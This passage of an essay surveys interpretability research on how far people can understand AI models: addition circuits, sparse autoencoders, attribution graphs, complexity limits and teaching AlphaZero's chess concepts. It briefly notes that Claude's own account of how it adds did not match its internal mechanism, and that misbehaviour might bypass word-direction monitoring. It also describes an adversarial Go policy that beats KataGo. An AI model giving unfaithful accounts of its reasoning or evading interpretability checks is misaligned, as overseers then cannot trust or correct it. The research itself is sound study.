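The two accounts may have been hard to tell apart partly because of the mathematics. Any quantity that depends only on where one card goes can be built from a constant and the entries of the main set of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found, so traces of those matrices in the network fit both accounts. The accounts differ on which operation the network carries out, and Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments to test the properties of the circuit they proposed.

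They say that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". This is a serious problem, but it is not cognitive closure, because people could understand both explanations and think of ways to test them.

### Addition in language models

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, unlike a network that does nothing but add. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the clock algorithm in three mid-sized language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

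"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent numbers as a kind of helix, or spiral. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks the size of a number, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of 2 tracks whether the number is even. The circles of 10 and 100 could give the sum of 36 and 59. Moving forward 9 places from 6 on the circle of 10 ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. Moving forward 59 places from 36 on the circle of 100 ends at 95.

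To test whether GPT-J used this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model sums with the first number changed. Partway through each run, they replaced the activations for the changed number with the ones their formula predicted for the original number. In the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.21 points on average. Using the model's own activations for the original number raised it by 8.34. A formula with as many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09, so the circles mattered.

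They also traced the order of events in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the central step in the model, though they suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities to build the helix for the sum. The helix also explained less in Llama than in the other models, and in GPT-J it did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary on three other number tasks, including division. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, read numbers one digit at a time, so they must need extra steps. Nikankin and colleagues, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, claim that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb and have no definite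 algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark admit that the clock could be one of several methods running at once.

Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is partly similar, with one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. But in this account the last digit comes from something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5, and the researchers didn't describe it as a rotation. They found that the model also used this table entry in text that contained no sums. The entry was active when the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, 1995. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. When asked how it did the addition, the model described carrying the 1, so its explanation would not have revealed this mechanism.

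These results show that researchers can find unfamiliar mechanisms in language models too, but not that most of what such models do will be as easy to understand. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that did only one task, knew the right answer to all 12,769 questions, and still needed a lot of manual work. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Barez and colleagues list the modular addition work among results on toy models.

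Two-digit addition should also be about as easy to explain as anything a language model does, since the right answers are known and mathematicians have studied the possible methods for centuries. Researchers still lack a complete account of it, so they will probably find it much harder to explain how a model writes a legal argument. But the gap in the account of GPT-J is a missing step between two things they can already describe, and nothing about it suggests that people could never understand the step.

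## Whether a large model has an explanation short enough to find and hold

Researchers have a fairly full account of how small networks add numbers and a partial account of how language models do it. A large model also translates, writes code and finds rhymes. If every ability had its own mechanism, the full theory would be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole, unless researchers found a shorter account that covered many mechanisms at once.

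### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed, roughly, that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Suppose one person memorises the weekday of each of the about 36,525 dates in a century, while another remembers the weekday on which the century began, the lengths of the months and the rule for leap years. Both can give the weekday of any date in that century, but the second person needs only about a dozen facts, and by Wilkenfeld's standard understands the calendar better.

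On this view, a short explanation helps even someone with a perfect memory, who would still understand the calendar better by learning the rule. It follows that if a model has no description much shorter than its weights, nobody could understand it very well, however much they could remember.

A compressed file is short too, but it meets only part of Wilkenfeld's definition. He also requires that the person have a way to get information out of the representation and some sense of which information is relevant. Someone with a compressed file of weights has to unpack it and run the network to learn anything, so the file helps them no more than the original weights did. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) mention a similar idea, that an explanation should be "efficiently queriable", in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*.

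The shortest description is not always the best explanation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer from them. A strategy book is much longer, but a player who wants to know who is ahead learns far more from it. A usable account of a model would have to be short enough to hold in mind, accurate enough to trust and easy enough to consult, and researchers can measure how close their present methods come.

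### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers often measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by comparing its approximation $\hat{h}$ with the layer's actual activations $h$:

$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1.

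In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million patterns on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 patterns were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A person who spent ten seconds on each label, eight hours a day, would need about 32 years to read the largest dictionary.

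The missing 35% might be unimportant noise, or it might contain much of what makes the model good. Researchers can test this by putting the approximation back into the model and measuring how much worse it gets. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million patterns in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With the approximation in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the approximation had lost some of what the extra training added.

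*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that a bigger dictionary would solve the problem. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an autoencoder's error, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. If the error came only from rare properties that a small dictionary had no room for, a larger dictionary should have fixed more of those passages.

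The patterns also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different starting points, and in one case, with 131,000 patterns on a part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the patterns matched. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes, along with duplicated patterns and patterns that never activate. Because the patterns change so much from one run to the next, they can't be a simple inventory of what is in the model.

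### How much an attribution graph explains

Even a perfect dictionary would only name the parts. To show how they affect each other, Anthropic's researchers draw attribution graphs, the method behind the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. *Circuit Tracing* describes how they build one:

1. They train a stand-in for the model's neurons. It consists of features that are mostly inactive, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones.
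2. They run a single prompt through the model, record everything the stand-in gets wrong, and add it back as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens.
3. With those things fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum, $\sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph.
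4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, then group and label the remaining features by hand.

The second step guarantees that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, because the correction makes up any difference between them. Without the correction, the largest stand-in for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the stand-in would presumably have done better on easier ones.

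The graphs are also big. About a hundred features are active on each token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has around 2,000, with up to two million connections between them. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to take in at once. Each graph also covers only one output on one prompt. Researchers can look at connections that hold across all prompts, but these are often harder to read because unrelated features interfere with each other.

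Lindsey and colleagues used a stand-in with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is much less than understanding a quarter of the model, because they chose the prompts, judged for themselves what was satisfying, and had only partial success even on those prompts. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, so other groups can at least use the method.

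In one of the successes, the model had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme instead of improvising until it needed one. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

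They found planned words like this in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have had no feature for the planned word. The graph looks the same either way, so it is hard to know how much the method misses.

The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When the researchers asked an 18-layer model for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and supplied the N, it added "DAG". The graph shows how the last three words each contributed a letter, but "National" seems to have almost no effect. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the model's attention goes.

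### Models trained to have short explanations

OpenAI's researchers tried to shorten the explanation by changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which Gao cites as progress, they trained small language models whose weights were mostly zero on Python code. For each simple task they chose, they then removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance and counted what was left.

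One task was to close a quotation in Python code, where the closing mark must match the opening one, single or double. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has about nine parts. It still works when the researchers delete the rest of the model, and the model fails the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

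Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is good evidence that the length of an explanation depends partly on how a network was trained, so a long explanation of an ordinary model doesn't prove that the task required one. At least for small models, the result also weakens Wolfram's expectation that an understandable network would lose most of its power, because the models compared performed equally well.

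But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability. The researchers also have early results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which would matter more in practice because nobody is likely to spend a hundred times as much to retrain a frontier model.

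### The part of a model that words can name

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers tried a different way to find a manageable part of a large model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. To build it, the researchers work out how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's final activations, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

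$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every word. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could talk about in many situations, rather than the word it is about to say.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

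Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, which would be a poor score for a sparse autoencoder. But they seem to have a large effect on the model's answers. In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers used another method to locate each hidden step, then divided its pattern into the part the word directions could express and the part they couldn't. Swapping the first part, which usually made up 10–15% of the variation, changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger second part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the model from bringing the concept back into the word directions at later layers.

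They also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token. In the heaviest version, the model failed almost every question that needed a hidden intermediate step, but it judged the sentiment of a text and picked answers out of a passage about as well as before.

The percentage of variation captured is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Ten per cent of the variation can include most of what matters for one kind of task, and an autoencoder that captures 65% could miss something essential. It is also encouraging that a list of 25 words is short enough to read, and for some questions about a model's reasoning, people may not need to understand the remaining variation.

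Some questions about a model can't be answered from its word directions alone. When a model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced its word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the part of the model that writes Spanish doesn't depend on the word direction for "Spanish". The researchers warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass the word directions in the same way.

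### Weak tools, sheer size or unfamiliar concepts

Part of a model could be unexplained because the tools are bad, because the model has too many mechanisms, or because it uses concepts that people don't have. Coverage figures can't show which cause is responsible, since an autoencoder that misses 35% of the variation would get the same score in each case. But what researchers find when they look closer should differ depending on the cause.

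If the tools are at fault, better ones should explain more of the same model. There is already direct evidence that they are at fault. Attribution graphs do not explain why attention patterns form, autoencoders make errors that a linear function can predict, and OpenAI's sparse models show that an ordinary model's circuits can be longer than the task requires.

If size is the problem, researchers should keep finding pieces they understand without ever running out of them, which also fits the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even on simple prompts, and that nearly every prompt revealed several mechanisms working in parallel. They call many of the active features "boring". When the model adds numbers, for instance, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, or make the model more likely to answer with a number.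 Such features make an explanation longer but are easy to understand.

The length of an explanation may grow more slowly than the number of weights, because models reuse mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for a concept in several languages, and these shared features were more common in it than in a smaller, less capable model. One description of a shared mechanism can replace separate descriptions for each language. Explanatory optimists would hope for this pattern, but comparing two models can't establish how the length of an explanation grows with model size.

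Unfamiliar concepts should show up differently. Researchers would find a pattern with several tools and confirm that it reliably changed the model's behaviour, but nobody could describe it even after a long effort. None of this work reports such a pattern, but the tools are badly suited to finding one. Researchers can't interpret error nodes at all, and the Jacobian lens has entries only for concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary.

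But the lens can also miss ordinary concepts, such as the length of a line of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the correct width, which requires it to track their length, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, so the model normally keeps the count where the lens doesn't detect it. The features outside the word directions seem to deal mainly with grammar and bookkeeping.

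The researchers couldn't always tell which problem they had. Swapping countries in the lens usually changed the model's answers correctly, but swapping small numbers often failed. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the word directions, or it represents them in a form that doesn't match the words "three" and "four". The lens also shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, where there may be nothing to read or the lens may not work. At present, there is a strong case that weak tools and the sheer size of models limit human understanding, while the case that people lack the necessary concepts rests on the absence of an explanation.

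### A search that can take too long

A mathematical obstacle may limit what better tools can do. Adolfi and colleagues tested the common assumption that full access to a network's weights makes it easy to find out how the network works. They treated the search for a circuit as a computational problem and asked how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network.

One of their questions is whether a network has a set of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output on a given input when the rest of the network is removed. A researcher can easily check one set by deleting the other neurons and running what is left, but a network with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

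A cleverer method could skip most of those checks, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, including some in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. A method counts as fast here if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

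The proof disguises a known hard problem as a network. Suppose someone has a list of people and of which pairs know each other, and wants to find $k$ people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that a circuit of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons is enough exactly when such a group exists. A group of 20 people contains 190 pairs, so the question becomes whether 190 + 20 + 2 = 212 neurons are enough. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could therefore find the group quickly too.

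Limiting the search to very small circuits doesn't help. A network with a million neurons has about $3 \times 10^{53}$ different sets of ten, and under another standard conjecture, no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. The problem stays hard even if the network also has few inputs and outputs and no large weights. Adolfi and colleagues report that finding a circuit close to the smallest is also infeasible in general.

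It is also NP-hard to determine whether a small circuit matches the network on every possible input. For a language model, even checking a proposed circuit by brute force would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to explain. The proofs use networks whose weights were chosen to encode a puzzle, while training produces weights that are good at predicting text. Training is also hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the right weights for a network of just three neurons is NP-complete, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. They can do this because they don't need a method that always works or the best possible weights.

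Researchers can relax their demands in the same way by giving up on finding the smallest circuit. They can remove neurons one at a time, keep each removal that leaves the output unchanged, and stop when removing any remaining neuron would change the output. For one input and a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about half a million runs. The resulting circuit may be many times larger than the smallest one, and researchers would have no easy way to know. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same three researchers, proves that fast methods exist for some other less demanding questions.

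Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases, so the reply is a reasonable hope based on experience with other hard problems. The theorems do refute the idea that access to the weights is enough, since the search is hard even when the searcher can see everything. But Adolfi and colleagues define the problem without reference to who is solving it, so the results apply equally to people, machines and any combination of them, and give no support to cognitive closure. A far more intelligent system might find better shortcuts for the networks that exist, but it could not have a fast method for all of them unless the conjectures are false.

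### How to read almost any algorithm into a network

A candidate explanation is useful only if researchers can tell whether it is true. The most developed standard for this is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm.

The definition needs two translations. One, $\tau$, turns the network's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. The other, $\omega$, turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an accurate description if

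$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted change $i$, where $L$ is the network and $H$ is the algorithm. In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe an algorithm that receives four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two answers are the same. In a network that does this, one neuron computes the first digit minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both turn negative results into zero. If the first two digits match, both neurons are at 0, and otherwise one of them is at 1. So "these two neurons are equal" translates into "the first two digits match".

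To test the translation, a researcher can give the network the digits 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the output is 0. The researcher then sets those two neurons to the values they have when the digits begin 1, 1. According to the algorithm, both pairs should now count as matching and the output should change to 1, which it does.

That translation only has to compare two numbers, but the general definition doesn't require it to be simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. This is possible because a layer's activations usually contain enough information to identify the input. The translation can work out the input and then calculate the value the algorithm should have at that point.

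Their experiments used a task in which a model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Language models with random, untrained weights can't do this. Yet by fitting a complicated translation, the researchers matched such models to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy on tests that intervened on the activations. The match came from the translation, so it didn't show that the models were using the algorithm.

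Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only simple translations, typically linear ones, in which a property corresponds to a direction in the activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who drop this restriction have no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. They conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without some assumption about how networks store information.

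Philosophers noticed long ago that if any mapping between physical states and the steps of a program counts, even a rock runs every program. Geiger and colleagues discuss such triviality arguments and warn that loose rules for mapping lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They suggest choosing between rules by looking at generalisation and prediction. An explanation is worth keeping if researchers can use it to predict what the network will do in cases they didn't use to find it.

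This answer is sensible but probably doesn't settle every case, because a translation that had itself learned to solve the task could also succeed on new sentences. One check is to fit the same kind of translation to an untrained network and distrust any method that does equally well there. Another is to examine how much of the calculation happens in the translation. When Texas was swapped for California, for example, the new answer came from the model rather than from the translation.

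Even then, there may be more than one correct description. Geiger and colleagues describe a second version of the four-digit algorithm that stores the final answer and whether the first two digits match, but never checks whether the last two match. The two stored values already determine that. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is 1, the last pair must match as well. Relabelling the variables turns either version into the other without losing information. Which one describes a network better depends on which changes to the network count as basic.

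An AI system that looked for explanations would face the same choice. Without a limit on complexity, it might be even more likely than a person to go wrong, because it could fit much more elaborate translations and so more easily match a network to an algorithm the network doesn't run.

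## Whether people can learn the concepts a machine uses

Researchers have tested whether people can learn unfamiliar concepts that a machine uses, though they cannot search directly for alien concepts, the ones that nobody could ever make understandable to people. Chess and Go suit these tests because programs play both games far better than any person and researchers can score every move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

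AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, which guides a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations. This is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than tests on networks that learned from human captions, although the rules of chess may lead any strong player to some of the same ideas.

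Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that settle such positions are probably ones the program learned late in training. From each position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more active along the preferred line, so the researchers looked for a vector $v$ that solves

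$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and of a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero. In the simplest case only one entry is left, and the condition says that one neuron is at least as active at every step of the better line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

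Many of the resulting vectors represented ideas that players already knew, or applied to only one position. To remove those, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They used an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, training on the concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

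The researchers also tested each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its vector from patterns of activation in human games and from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. A concept that passes this test is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in the human ones, but a human may still have thought of it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

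| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern imply at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. Even at 0.3, the gain would be more than twice the standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

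The cause of the gain is less clear, because the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who did both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they think players this experienced look for strange moves anyway. The scores may also understate what the players learned. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second round and then played something else.

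### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could advance to attack it, then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

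Human players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of this concept were familiar separately but the combination was new. A new combination of old ideas is unlikely to be an alien concept, so the success is less surprising than their phrase "superhuman knowledge" might suggest.

The researchers also had trouble describing the concepts. Their method produces a vector and some example positions for each concept but no description, and they warn that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. The grandmasters were not required to describe the concepts. They may have acquired something like the intuition that physicists develop for quantum mechanics, but without the written theory that physicists start from. They could use the concepts and test them on new positions, but nobody has shown that they could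 state them.

### Why the filter matters

We can't learn from the study how common unteachable concepts are. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. Even if the grandmasters had learned every concept they saw, we still wouldn't know whether people could learn the ones the filters removed.

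The filter's rejection of 97.6% of the candidates also doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Many candidates would have failed because they were already familiar, or because they applied to only one position and so had nothing general to teach. The filter tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. A grandmaster might easily learn a concept that the network couldn't, or fail to learn one that it could. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a direction in the activations, so they would have missed any that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form.

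These design choices are reasonable because the aim was to find something worth teaching. But they mean the result supports only the claim that people can learn some machine concepts. It can't support explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can learn most or all of them.

### What Go players picked up

In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Strong programs later became publicly available, and professionals began to train with them. This gave researchers an experiment with many more players than the four grandmasters.

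*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. Human play became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

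This suggests that players didn't only copy, but copying probably explains part of the improvement. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of a strong program. Moves improved most early in the game, when memorised sequences help most, although Choi and colleagues point out that players are also most uncertain then. Both studies also used a program to rate the moves, so a player who imitates programs without knowing why their moves work will score well.

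Go provides a clearer case of people learning a strategy from a machine. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones, because KataGo often fails to detect that such a ring is in danger. No human had found this weakness, although it is simple to describe, and human players could learn to exploit it by studying the program's games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the strategy without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

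### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for the concepts AI models use, much as Go players extend their vocabulary to describe new ideas. It starts from the premise that machines and people use different concepts to make sense of the world. When researchers find a neuron that responds to positive and negative opinions and call it a "sentiment neuron", the familiar word encourages them to assume that the model's concept matches their own. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, reminds them that they still have to check whether it does.

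A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would hardly ever apply, and a word like "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think complete circuit diagrams are too detailed and tests of a model's outputs are too coarse.

To show that the idea can work, they add a word to a model's vocabulary. The word starts as an arbitrary vector, and training adjusts only that vector until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

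In one trial, Gemma, a Google model, had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries with probability $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 69\%$. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that its chance of finding the number was only about 20% after a hundred tries. With a new word meaning roughly "varied", it spread out its guesses and needed far fewer.

That word conveyed a human concept to the machine, and the researchers trained another to convey a machine concept to people, namely what Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and the worst. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good by this standard, Gemma gave an effusive one. When asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma had scored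 lowest. The average scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

These tests measure whether a model can learn a word, and they didn't require any person to learn one. The paper's title is also stronger than its argument. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may be describable at length in ordinary language, but say a single word is better because people can reuse it and combine it with others. If they are right, lacking a word for a concept makes it awkward to discuss but doesn't prevent people from understanding it.

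In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model could explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple properties of answers, such as being flattering, wrong or one sentence long, in a small version of Gemma. They then asked the model what each word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with that description, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. Descriptions that a larger model compiled from Gemma's answers closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

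Gemma gave an odd synonym, "lack", for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people don't use "lack" to mean "brief".

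Yet anyone can understand the finding and use it to get a shorter recipe. Why two models treat "lack" this way remains unexplained. The researchers also chose the seven properties from existing human concepts so that they could check the answers. If a model described a concept that people didn't have, researchers could still test whether the description produced the right behaviour, but they might not be able to tell what the description had left out.

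### Predicting an algorithm without knowing how it works

People who have never studied machine learning can predict some complicated systems well. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can do this exactly when the concept an algorithm uses meets three conditions. The concept must be *available*, meaning that it comes to mind easily; *compact*, meaning that people can think of it as one idea; and *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way.

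They tested this on 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ordering political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed sorted by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest result in the first group, 79.6%, was higher than the best in the second, 61.6%.

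A system's complexity made little difference to how well people predicted its rankings. They did well when a large language model ranked posts by the quality of the writing, but badly when a trivial program ranked them by the share of their punctuation that was commas. A system with billions of weights is therefore not necessarily unpredictable.

The theory is partly true by definition, though. If an algorithm is "aligned" when it applies a concept as people do, then people who have spotted the concept will be able to predict what the algorithm does. Five of the 20 algorithms that broke a condition also had random noise added to their scores, which would have limited anyone's accuracy.

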